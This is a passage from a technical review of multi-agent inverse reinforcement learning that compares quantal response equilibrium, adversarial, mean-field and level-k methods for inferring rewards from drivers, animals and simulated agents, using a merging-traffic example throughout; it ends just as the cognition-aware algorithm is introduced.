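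It would help to know when a game has only one QRE, but *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) remarks that nobody has fully worked out the conditions. For two drivers, there is a simple check. A one-point change in B's rate shifts A's response by at most β(1 + c_A)/4 points, and a one-point change in A's rate shifts B's by at most β(1 + c_B)/4. If the product of these bounds is below 1, repeated adjustments shrink toward zero and there is a single equilibrium. With the values of c_A and c_B used here, that holds when β is below about 2.4. At β = 2, the only equilibrium has A going 31% of the time and B 74%, so A, who has more to lose, yields more often.

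McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in almost all games, the logit QRE selects one Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks. At the merge, increasing β gradually from 0 leads to the equilibrium in which A nearly always yields. At β = 4, A goes 3% of the time in this equilibrium, far from what was recorded.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a more general condition for games in which any number of players each choose once. They use a matrix C to describe how each player's behaviour affects each player's costs, and prove that the QRE is unique if C + Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀ(C + Cᵀ)z ≥ 0 for every vector z. When costs depend only on which actions two players take, as at the merge, the condition holds only if the interaction is zero-sum, so that one player's loss is the other's gain. Both drivers lose from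 a collision, so the merge fails the condition at every β, even where the simpler check guarantees a single equilibrium.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues focus mainly on design. They search for tolls and subsidies that would make a desired pattern, such as avoiding collisions or sharing a resource fairly, the only equilibrium. If the pattern assigns each player one definite action, they solve a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. Otherwise they adjust C in small steps and recompute the equilibrium each time. A designer can choose a C that guarantees a unique equilibrium, but an observer who imposed the same restriction when inferring real drivers' costs would exclude many of the situations in which drivers get in each other's way.

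### Games that unfold over time

Most interactions involve more than one decision. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), McKelvey and Palfrey extended their idea to games played in sequence, treating each decision as if a separate agent made it. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, defines a logit QRE for Markov games by requiring every agent to follow the logit rule in every state. The value of an action then includes later rewards, which depend on everyone's policies.

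This raises the question of what a future situation is worth to someone who will choose noisily in it. Suppose A is approaching a junction where going will be worth 0.25 and yielding 0, and β is 4. A perfect chooser would count on 0.25. If A allows for yielding by mistake 27% of the time, the expected reward is only about 0.18. With the entropy bonus included, the figure is 0.33. The soft Bellman equations use this last figure:

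v(s) = (1/β)·ln Σ exp(β·Q(s, a)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′),

π(a | s) = exp(β·(Q(s, a) − v(s))).

Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, the sum in the second line runs over possible next states s′, and π is the policy. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes perfect choice, has the largest Q(s, a) in place of the logarithm in the first line.

The right figure depends on what the randomness represents. If A yields for reasons the observer can't see, such as a sleeping child in the back, then 0.33 is exactly what A can expect from picking the better option each time, counting those hidden reasons. If A yields by mistake, 0.18 is more accurate, and the soft equations exaggerate the appeal of places with many options. An observer using them would then misread some of the routes A takes to those places.

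Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, built an equilibrium concept and an inference method on these equations. They have no separate β, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the size of the rewards do its work. In their games each player moves through states of their own, and the others affect only the rewards. Let yⱼ record how much time player j spends taking each action in each state, with later time discounted. Player i's rewards are then

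rᵢ = bᵢ + Σ Cᵢⱼ·yⱼ,

where the sum runs over all players j. The vector bᵢ holds what player i likes regardless of anyone else, and Cᵢⱼ says how j's habits change that. Cᵢⱼ could, for instance, make a lane less attractive the more time other drivers spend in it. This is a real restriction, since players respond to how much others use the lane overall and can't brake for a particular car.

An equilibrium exists if each Cᵢᵢ is negative semidefinite, which roughly means that an activity doesn't get more rewarding the more a player does it. The equilibrium is unique if C + Cᵀ is negative semidefinite, where C is the full matrix. This is the condition of Yu, Salfity and colleagues with the sign reversed, because the players here have rewards instead of costs. The proof treats the time yᵢ as the player's choice, rather than the policy. Any local maximum of expected reward plus entropy is then also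 a global maximum.

To find the equilibrium for given b and C, Chen and colleagues write down the equations that y and v must satisfy. These include a balance condition, which requires the time spent in a state to match the time arriving there. A solver minimises the sum of the squared violations, and a sum of zero means it has found an equilibrium. The inference method runs this solver inside a search.

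1. Start with random values for b and C.
2. Solve for the equilibrium y.
3. Work out how a small change in each entry of b and C would alter the squared gap between y and the observed behaviour. The implicit function theorem gives this from the equilibrium equations, without solving them again for each entry.
4. Change b and C in the direction that shrinks the gap, then replace them with the nearest values that the observer's constraints allow.
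5. Repeat from step 2 until the gap stops changing by more than 0.005, or for at most 100 rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a game in which two predators chase a prey on a 5-by-5 grid and win when both have it within reach. The data were 100 six-step trajectories from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which stood in for people. The baseline was the same method with every C set to zero, so that each player's rewards did not depend on the others. The full method brought the squared gap below 1, while the baseline stopped at about 591 on average. The full method also reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted and observed policies by a factor of at least 100.

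I think this result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 25 cells, five actions and three players, the method has to fit 375 entries in b and about 140,000 in C to 1,800 recorded moves. The comparison uses the same moves, so it measures how well the method reproduces the data it was fitted to.

The baseline's failure is also odd, because under the soft Bellman equations, rewards that ignore other players can reproduce any fixed set of policies in which every action has nonzero probability. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability is enough. The poor fit therefore probably comes more from trouble in the search, or limits on the allowed rewards, than from a need for coupling. A fairer test would change one predator's behaviour and check whether the inferred rewards predict how the other responds. Chen and colleagues call for tests on human data and suggest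 a collection of recorded driving trajectories.

Every round of this method requires solving for an equilibrium, which takes a lot of computation in long games or large groups. Adversarial and mean-field methods are meant to avoid that computation.

### Responding to what just happened

In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) reject both Nash equilibrium and QRE for games like the merge. Like Bergerson, they consider Nash equilibrium unrealistic for people. They object to QRE because computing one is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, which they say makes inverting it "generally intractable". That claim is too strong, because inverting QRE in the merge never required computing an equilibrium. The difficulty does arise in larger games, where the observer sees many situations too rarely to learn how often people choose each action just by counting.

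They propose two alternatives, CE-ML and LBR-ML. CE-ML assumes a correlated equilibrium. In a game with two players and two actions, every correlated equilibrium is a weighted mixture of at most five known patterns, and CE-ML looks for the rewards and weights that make the recorded actions most likely. LBR-ML assumes no shared signals. Each driver applies the logit rule to the other driver's last action. For any finite β, the pair's behaviour settles into a single long-run pattern, which avoids the problem of multiple equilibria.

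Assuming that A and B each respond to the other's last action, instead of playing a QRE, greatly changes the collision costs inferred at the merge. After a meeting in which B yielded, going looks worth 1 to A, so with β = 4 A goes 98% of the time. To reach 73% overall, A must go about 35% of the time after B went, which implies a collision cost of only 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.37 for B. With the same frequencies and β, QRE gave 0.88 for A and 0.51 for B. The order of the meetings would make the two models easy to tell apart, because under QRE A goes 73% of the time whatever B did last. However, LBR-ML treats the observations as independent, so it doesn't use their order.

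In their experiments, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared their methods with ICE, an earlier method that looks for rewards under which the observed frequencies form an approximate correlated equilibrium. They didn't run QRE or Nash equilibrium. The traffic tests used SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles, to model two cars approaching an intersection with no lights or signs. The rewards depended on features such as urgency and the risk of a near-collision, and the task was to recover the weight of each feature.

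| Test | ICE | CE-ML | LBR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract go-or-wait game, average error in weights | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Traffic game, average error in weights | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Traffic with signals, actions predicted correctly | 41.8% | 86.4% | not reported |
| Traffic without signals, actions predicted correctly | not reported | not reported | 72.6% |

The figures in the top two rows are for 2,000 observations. In the abstract game, guessing 0.5 for every weight would give an error of 0.15, so ICE and LBR-ML learned very little. In the traffic game, guessing zero for everything would give an error of 0.125, which ICE barely improved on, while CE-ML did much better. But the researchers generated the data for the first three tests from a correlated equilibrium, which is what CE-ML assumes.

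The last test is closest to ordinary driving, since nothing coordinated the cars. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues say that the methods based on correlated equilibrium no longer fitted well, and report accuracy only for LBR-ML. Its accuracy was 72.6% both when β was fixed at 1 for both drivers and when it was estimated (as 1 for one driver and 3 for the other), though the estimated version came closer to the observed mix of joint actions. The simulated drivers had no independently known weights in this test, so it doesn't show whether the inferred weights were right.

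### Are people's expectations correct?

QRE assumes that people make mistakes when choosing their own actions but correctly anticipate how likely others are to take each action. This seems unrealistic, because people often misjudge one another. Defenders of QRE usually reply that it predicts average behaviour well in a wide range of experiments, including auctions, bargaining and coordination games.

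In one experiment described in the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues, two people earned money only if they made different choices, and each preferred the outcome that gave them 6 and the other 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people concede the larger share 25% of the time. A logit QRE with β = 0.4 predicts about 40%, and the participants conceded 37% of the time. The primer also describes a prisoner's dilemma in which 20 to 25% of people cooperated. Nash equilibrium predicts that nobody will, while QRE with the same β comes close to the observed rate.

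A more demanding test uses groups in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but volunteering is costly. With the experiment's payoffs, Nash equilibrium implies that nobody volunteers 12.5% of the time in a group of three and 22% of the time in a group of twelve. In the laboratory, however, this outcome became rarer as groups grew from three to twelve. QRE predicts that it will be rare in large groups, because with enough people someone will probably volunteer, if only by mistake.

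Haile and colleagues question how much such successes prove. They show that if researchers can choose any distribution for the disturbances, QRE can match any behaviour that gives every action some probability, in any game. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 2. If the disturbance adds 2 to the worse option 90% of the time, and subtracts enough the rest of the time to average zero, people will choose the worse option 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues answer that applied work assumes independent disturbances with identical distributions, which rules this out. In the 6-and-2 game, that assumption confines the symmetric QRE to between 25% and 50%. I think this reply succeeds for the volunteering experiment. It is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma, because QRE can fit any cooperation rate below 50% and some of the people whose cooperation is modelled as a mistake may have wanted to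 be kind.

Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a logit QRE with the same β for both players didn't fit the data, and another in which QRE fitted only after the researchers added a parameter for risk aversion.

Even the clear successes carry over only partly to inferring rewards. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and adjusts only β, so a good fit is informative. At the merge, the payoffs are unknown, and for any β some pair of costs fits the recorded behavior perfectly, whether or not the drivers' expectations are correct.

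Varying the situation would expose some errors. If A is convinced that B goes 20% of the time, whatever B actually does, A's rate will stay at 73% when B becomes more cautious, whereas QRE predicts that it will rise. But varying how often B goes would not reveal that A always believes q, the probability that B goes, is half its true value. Expectations enter A's choice only through the product q(1 + c), so halving q has the same effect as halving 1 + c. A driver who halves q and has a collision cost of 2.76 behaves exactly like one who estimates q correctly and has a cost of 0.88, so an observer who assumes QRE will report 0.88 for both.

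Some variants of QRE relax the assumption. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a 2009 variant in which players differ in how accurately they choose and can be wrong about how accurately others choose. In the merge example, this would add each driver's guess about the other's β to the unknowns, and the observer already has one more unknown than they can determine.

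## How are these models fitted to long games, continuous motion and large groups?

The merging game is small enough to invert by hand, because each driver has two actions and a meeting lasts one step. Driving on a real road involves more cars and many more decisions. The usual way to fit a reward to such records is maximum likelihood, which means looking for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. For a single agent with β set to 1, the standard version, maximum-entropy IRL, gives a trajectory τ the probability

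p(τ) = (1/Z) · p₀(τ) · exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and p₀(τ) is the chance that the environment responds to the agent's actions as it does along τ. Z, the partition function, is the sum of p₀(τ)·exp(r₁ + … + r_T) over every possible trajectory. The observer can't ignore Z, because a reward that scores people's observed behaviour highly doesn't explain that behaviour if it scores every alternative just as highly.

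That sum can be too large to compute directly. Three agents with five actions each have 5^150, or about 10^105, possible sequences of joint actions over 50 steps. The soft Bellman equations avoid listing the sequences by working through the states. This removes the exponential growth with time but not with the number of agents. On a 5-by-5 grid, three agents can be in 15,625 combinations of positions, and ten agents in about 95 trillion. As noted earlier, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) adds another difficulty when there are several agents, because it has no direct formula and generally has to be solved again for every candidate reward.

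### Taking turns to respond

Yu and colleagues designed their 2019 method, multi-agent adversarial IRL (MA-AIRL), to avoid both problems. They replaced QRE with a new solution concept, logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). For a game with one step, they define it by an imaginary procedure:

1. Give every agent an arbitrary action.
2. Redraw one agent's action using the logit rule, holding the others' current actions fixed.
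3. Do the same for the next agent, and keep going round the group indefinitely.

The equilibrium is the long-run frequency of each combination of actions, and it is unique for any finite β. In longer games, the procedure starts at the last step and works backwards, and each action's value includes later rewards and an entropy bonus.

LSBRE can differ a lot from QRE. With β = 4 and collision costs of 0.88 for A and 0.51 for B, A goes 26% of the time under LSBRE and B 75%, but both go in only 2 or 3% of meetings. In the QRE that matches the record, where the drivers choose independently, both go in 29% of meetings. Collisions are rarer under LSBRE because each driver's choice depends on what the other is doing.

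The joint probability of everyone's actions still has no formula, so Yu and colleagues use a pseudolikelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of each agent's action given the others' actions at that step. They prove that, with enough data from an LSBRE, maximising this product gives the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood.

Suppose again that both drivers went in 13% of meetings at the merge. B went in 40% of meetings, so A went in 32.5% of those. Under the logit rule, this rate equals 1/(1 + exp(4c)), so A's collision cost c is about 0.18. Meetings in which B yielded provide no information about c, because A couldn't have collided in them.

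This shortcut is risky if the drivers can't see each other's choices. In that case A goes 73% of the time whether or not B does, and the same calculation gives a c of −0.25, which would mean that A enjoys collisions, whereas QRE gave 0.88. An observer who checked would notice the problem, because LSBRE also predicts that A goes 98% of the time when B yields, not 73%. The risk is smaller in a long game with short steps, where each driver can see what the other did a moment ago. Yu and colleagues also used a simpler version in their experiments, in which each agent's estimated reward depends only on the state and its own action.

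### A classifier that leaves a reward behind

In a long game, even one agent's conditional probabilities involve a partition function. MA-AIRL estimates it by sampling, using a set of artificial imitators that act in a simulator. Each imitator has a policy q. For each agent there is also a classifier, called a discriminator, that estimates the probability that a given action came from the recorded "expert" and not from the imitator:

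D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + q(a | s)).

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts f so that D is better at telling the two sources apart. The second uses reinforcement learning to make the imitators' behavior harder for D to tell from the experts'. If training succeeds, the imitators behave like the experts, and D is ½ everywhere.

The form of D matters at this point. When D is ½, exp(f) equals q, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. With β = 1, the soft Bellman equations make that logarithm equal to Q(s, a) − v(s), the advantage of the action over the state's overall value. The advantage isn't yet a reward, because it includes everything that follows from the action. Yu and colleagues therefore split it:

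f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γ·h(s′) − h(s).

In the discounted sum of f along a trajectory, the h terms cancel except at the two ends. The function h can therefore account for the long-term value, while g serves as the estimated reward. In the single-agent case, g equals the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions.

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced MA-GAIL to imitate several agents at once. MA-GAIL also trains imitators against discriminators, but it doesn't build q into D, so no reward can be recovered from its discriminators once they reach ½.

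The tests used three simulated tasks. In navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In communication, a speaker helps a listener reach a landmark. In keep-away, an adversary has to guess another agent's target and tries to block the way to it. The experts, trained by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, supplied 200 episodes of 50 steps each. Yu and colleagues report two correlations between estimated and true rewards. Rank correlation measures how well the two agree on the order of cases, and linear correlation measures how close their relationship is to a straight line.

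| Task | Measure | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Rank | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Navigation | Linear | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Communication | Rank | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Communication | Linear | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-away, average of two agents | Rank | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Keep-away, average of two agents | Linear | 0.445 | 0.694 |

MA-AIRL did better than MA-GAIL throughout, but MA-GAIL doesn't aim to recover rewards. As one would expect, MA-GAIL's linear correlation in navigation started high and fell as training went on. The keep-away averages don't show that MA-AIRL's rank correlation was 0.907 for the adversary but only 0.534 for the agent trying to reach the target.

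LSBRE is a model of imperfect choice, but the experts in these tests had trained to maximize their scores. The high correlations therefore don't show that the method works for people who make errors or for large groups. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) pointed out that MA-AIRL needs a lot of data and that researchers had tested it with only a few agents.

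Bergerson's review, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes two other uses of adversarial training. One is Wang and Klabjan's 2018 method for zero-sum games, which trains agents against their strongest opponents to find a Nash equilibrium for the current reward estimate. It then adjusts the reward to narrow the gap between the demonstrators' performance and the equilibrium's. The demonstrators don't have to play perfectly, but the method assumes that they play reasonably well. It was robust to differences in the quality of play in a two-against-two predator–prey game.

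The other method, archive multi-agent adversarial IRL, starts with demonstrations from selfish experts in a maze. Whenever training produces trajectories in which the agents don't get in each other's way, the program stores them and sometimes uses them in place of the experts' own. This method found cooperative behaviour in fewer steps than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. But because it replaces some of the experts' trajectories, it learns a reward that would make agents cooperate, which may not be what the experts wanted.

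### Continuous motion

Steering and braking vary continuously, so the partition function becomes an integral, and most such integrals have no formula. A useful exception arises when value falls off quadratically around the best action. Suppose the best steering angle is u* and a driver who steers at angle u loses (k/2)(u − u*)² in value. Under the logit rule,

p(u) ∝ exp(−βk(u − u*)²/2),

which is a normal distribution with mean u* and variance 1/(βk). With β = 4 and k = 25, for instance, the standard deviation is 0.1. An observer can estimate u* from the driver's average angle and βk from the spread, but again can't separate β from the stakes, k.

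Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila used this kind of approximation in a 2021 method for general-sum games, in which one agent's gain needn't be another's loss. According to Bergerson, the method recovered reward parameters close to the true ones in two-player tests, including games with a leader and a follower, even when the agents' policies were suboptimal. It also doesn't run reinforcement learning during inference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) list its main restrictions in *MA-UITD*: the observer must know how the environment responds to actions, choose an equilibrium model, and approximate the game with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards near the recorded trajectories.

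The last restriction matters at a merge. If A pulled in ahead of B, an approximation around that path compares it with pulling in slightly earlier or at a slightly different angle. Dropping in behind B is too different from that path to be compared properly, although that alternative would reveal the most about how A weighs speed against safety.

*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga et al., 2019) extends maximum-entropy IRL to any number of players with continuous states and controls. It covers cooperative games, in which the players minimise a shared cost, and two forms of Nash equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player decides at the start what to do at every moment. In a feedback equilibrium, each player's action depends on the current state, so a driver who sees the other car speed up can brake. Feedback is the more realistic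 assumption for traffic, but open-loop games are easier to solve because the whole trajectory becomes a single choice.

This work included the ball-on-beam experiment, in which competitive estimates deteriorated when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels. Bergerson leaves open whether the noise affects the players' responses or the observer's inference. It probably affects the inference, since the researchers added it to imitate measurement error. The deterioration was worse because the competitive methods also need more separate estimations than the cooperative one, which fits a single shared cost. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021), by Mehr and colleagues, covers both predicting behaviour from costs and inferring costs from behaviour.

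### Treating a crowd as a distribution

When there are thousands of agents, each one has little effect on any other. Mean-field games therefore replace all the other agents with μ, the distribution of the population over states, so the method needs to model only one typical agent responding to μ. In equilibrium, the typical agent's policy is a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy.

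Chen, Liu and Khoussainov (2021) adapted maximum-entropy IRL to mean-field games. Bergerson explains that an ordinary mean-field game can have several equilibria, which biases the inference if the observer assumes the wrong one. Chen and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the rewards, which allows for suboptimal behaviour and, according to Bergerson, leaves a single equilibrium. Their method recovered the true rewards in tests.

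The merge shows how this can work. If every driver has the same collision cost c and meets a random member of a large population, the share p who go must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − p(1 + c)))).

The right-hand side falls as p rises, so there is exactly one solution. The patterns in which A usually goes and B usually yields disappear, because identical drivers can't have different habits. But entropy doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium in every game. Suppose an action is worth 2p − 1 when a share p of the population takes it, and the alternative is worth 0. With β = 4 there are three equilibria, in which about 2%, 50% and 98% of people take the action.

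The approximation also assumes that everyone in the population is alike, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to learn what individuals value. Suppose half the drivers have a collision cost of 0.5 and half have a cost of 2. With β = 4, the first group goes about 77% of the time and the second about 17%, for an overall rate of 47%. A method that makes this assumption would infer a collision cost of about 1.2, which is close to the average but far from either group's actual cost.

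A large population doesn't always justify modeling a distribution instead of individual agents. Bergerson cites simulations that compared the two approaches. For investment decisions, population-level models could adequately replace models of individual agents in large populations but not in small ones. For the spread of an epidemic, the researchers found the opposite.

### Cyclists, pedestrians and ride-hailing drivers

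Two studies from 2021 apply these methods to records of people. Alsaleh and Sayed used LSBRE and adversarial training to model cyclists and pedestrians in three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York City. Bergerson reports that the approach successfully handled suboptimal behaviour, randomised choices and negotiation between road users who meet. Alsaleh and Sayed warn that norms may differ elsewhere and recommend work in other cultures. Local customs also make inferred rewards harder to interpret. If everyone in a city passes on the left, the inferred reward may include a preference for the left, even though people are only doing what others expect.

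Oda's *Equilibrium Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Ride-hailing Vehicle Network* (2021) concerns drivers looking for passengers, where the best area to search depends on how many other drivers are already there. Oda models the drivers as playing a logit QRE on a road network and computes a policy for all the vehicles in equilibrium. Oda measures performance by a mismatched distance ratio, where lower is better. With complete data, the method scored 0.22 in one trial and 0.33 in another, compared with 0.94 and 1.08 for the better of two baselines and 2.87 and 2.38 for the other. The drivers' own behaviour scored 0.10 and 0.12, so the method could still improve. When 10% of the data was missing, the method's ratios rose to 0.41 and 0.54.

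These are large gains over the baselines in reproducing the routes people took, but they don't test the inferred rewards themselves.

### Averaging over what others might do

LSBRE has each agent respond to the others' actual actions. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam and colleagues instead have each agent respond to an average. Their method, MAMQL, learns for each agent i

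Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions and the average uses the others' current policies. The agent then applies the logit rule to Q̄ᵢ. At the merge, Q̄ for going is the familiar 1 − q(1 + c), with q equal to B's actual rate, as in QRE.

Averaging turns each agent's problem into a single-agent one. Haynam and colleagues can then apply an existing method, IQ-Learn, which fits Q directly to behaviour without a discriminator. They use the soft Bellman equations to recover a reward from Q̄, but this determines only each action's average reward. At an intersection with four drivers and three actions each, every state has 81 combinations of actions. Each driver's reward could be different for every combination, but the method determines only three averages per driver. An additional penalty on the reward function is needed to choose among the rewards that match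 those averages.

Haynam and colleagues measured how much true reward the learned policies earned in the gem-collecting game Gems, the cooking game Overcooked and a four-way intersection task where each driver gains 2 for arriving and loses 4 for a collision.

| Average return | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
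| IQ-Learn extended to joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also converged after 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The squared error of its estimated rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than that of the baselines. All the experts were again programs. Haynam and colleagues suggest that future work could model human biases, as Chan and colleagues did for single agents.

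### Rotating the evidence

Another way to manage with less data is to get more out of each demonstration, as *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does for teams of robots. If a team chases a target across an open floor, turning the whole scene by 90 degrees should turn everyone's movements by 90 degrees and change nothing else. The program therefore rotates and reflects each demonstration, keeping quantities such as distances the same. Four rotations and four reflections give eight versions of each demonstration, and the discriminators are trained on this larger set.

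Tian and colleagues proved that using the symmetry never raises the upper bound on the error in the estimated reward. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so a given estimate may not improve. They also tested the method in three simulated tasks, with different numbers of demonstrations, and on physical robots.

The proof assumes that the experts' joint policy is optimal, whereas MA-AIRL, MAMQL and MA-UITD all allow for logit noise. It also assumes that the policy respects the symmetry, but road users' behavior often doesn't. If people drive on the right, the mirror image shows them driving on the left, and adding it to the data would make it look as if they didn't care which side they drove on.

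### Learning from recordings alone

MA-AIRL needs a simulator to train its imitators, and MAMQL performs better with one, but biologists studying animals usually have only recordings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed MA-UITD for this case. It works from a fixed set of recordings, doesn't require a model of how the environment responds, and handles continuous actions.

The method separates what an agent wants from what it expects. A neural network learns a list of features Φ(s) that describes each state s, and agent i's reward is wᵢ·Φ(s), where the vector wᵢ holds that agent's preferences. For each possible action, the method estimates Ψᵢ, the discounted total of future features if the agent takes that action and the others behave as the agent expects. The action's value is wᵢ·Ψᵢ, and the agent chooses among actions by the logit rule.

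At the merge, the features could be "got ahead" and "collided", with weights w = (1, −c). For the action of going, Ψ is then (1 − q, q). Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives (1 − q) − qc, the same value as before. This separates the driver's expectation, which affects only Ψ, from the collision penalty, which affects only w.

Fitting gives recorded actions higher values than randomly sampled alternatives, which avoids the integral over continuous actions. It also keeps Ψ consistent over time, so that the total at one step equals the next state's features plus γ times the total from that state.

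Zhang and colleagues point out that different theories of reasoning correspond to different assumptions about what agents expect others to do. The model is a QRE if agents expect the others' true policies, and a quantal level-k model if a level-k agent expects level k − 1 behaviour. In practice, though, the researchers set expectations equal to the recorded behaviour, so their method will still infer the wrong weights for an animal that misjudges its partner.

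In simulations, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with MA-AIRL and MAMQL, measuring the linear correlation between estimated and true rewards in new episodes with discrete actions.

| Task | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents covering two landmarks | 0.641 | −0.140 | 0.940 |
| Pushing contest, agent seeking the target | 0.581 | −0.003 | 0.854 |
| Pushing contest, adversary | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.564 |
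| Gems | 0.230 | 0.142 | 0.711 |

MAMQL's collapse is hard to reconcile with the results of Haynam and colleagues, who found its reward estimates the most accurate. The two teams used different measures and mostly different tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tuned all three methods and gave them the same information about each state. Still, each team found its own method best, so these rankings need an independent check. With continuous actions, MA-UITD's correlations ranged from 0.339 for the adversary in the pushing contest to 0.828 for the landmark task.

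Zhang and colleagues then analyzed recordings of pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to earn a reward. The recordings come from a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MA-UITD. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. To keep the problem manageable, Zhang's team let the inferred reward depend only on each animal's position and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location, while the followers' rose strongly when their partner was close. The difference between followers and leaders was statistically significant at one short distance (p = 0.026), but there were only five pairs.

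The researchers interpret this to mean that the followers want to stay close to their partners. However, both mice had to be in the same zone to earn a reward, so a mouse that cared only about the reward would also have had reason to stay near its partner. The model has separate terms for each mouse's position and the distance between them, but no term for being in a reward zone together. A follower that expects its partner to lead it to the reward could therefore look like one that enjoys company.

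## How can a method infer how deeply people reason about one another?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), and most of the methods built for long games, assume that people predict one another correctly. Level-k reasoning instead assumes that people think only a limited number of steps about one another, so their expectations can be wrong, but in ways an observer can calculate. An observer who can work out how many steps each person takes no longer has to guess q, A's estimate of the probability that B will go.

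### Guessing games

The idea comes from laboratory experiments, the best known of which is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and someone who reasons one step further picks 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, first-round guesses clustered around 33 and 22, and hardly anyone picked 0.

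*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) applies the same levels to traffic. A level-0 driver doesn't consider what other drivers might do. A driver at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower and chooses the best response to how they would drive. For example, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1.

In the guessing game the prize is fixed, so a guess of 22 suggests that the player reasons at level 2. But on a road, the observer has to infer both the level of reasoning and the reward from the same behaviour.

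### The quantal level-k recursion

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, use a quantal level-k model, which adds logit noise to each step of reasoning. The observer first chooses a fixed rule for level 0. For every higher level k, a person's values and policy are

Q_k(s, a) = E[r(s′) + γ·max Q_k(s′, a′)],

π_k(a | s) = exp(β·Q_k(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q_k(s, a′)).

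Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the person's next actions a′. E is the average when everyone else follows their own level k−1 policy. The observer has already computed those policies, so the other people become a predictable part of the environment, and each level is an ordinary single-agent problem. The observer doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium, and a given set of rewards determines exactly one policy for each person at each level.

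The model also makes two less obvious assumptions. The first is that people attribute their own β to everyone else. The second, which follows from the maximum, is that people plan as if they will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, even though they choose noisily now. The soft Bellman equations instead give future choices an entropy bonus.

Suppose that at the merge a level-0 driver goes half the time and β is 4. If A is level-1, then q is 0.5, and A's record of going in 73% of meetings implies a collision cost c of about 0.5. If A is level-2, A works out what a level-1 B would do, which depends on B's cost. The estimates therefore depend on both drivers' levels.

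| A's level | B's level | A's collision cost | B's collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.09 or 1.03 | 0.23 or 1.26 |

The estimates in every row reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. In the second row, A's estimate is the same as under QRE, because a level-2 driver who meets a level-1 driver predicts that driver correctly. In the last row, two different pairs of costs fit. Although the model makes a single prediction from given rewards, an observer working backwards from behavior may find more than one set of rewards that fits.

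To tell the levels apart, the observer needs situations in which they imply different behaviour. Suppose A is at level 2, B is at level 1, and B drives a borrowed car, which raises B's collision cost from 1.20 to 2.20. B's rate of going falls from 40% to 8%. If A knows about the car, A's rate rises from 73% to 97%. If A were at level 1, A's rate would stay at 73%, because A would treat B as a level-0 driver, who goes half the time whatever is at stake.

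### Inferring levels and rewards together

Tian and colleagues describe each person's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Their algorithm, cognition-aware multi-agent IRL, searches for the unknown weights as follows.

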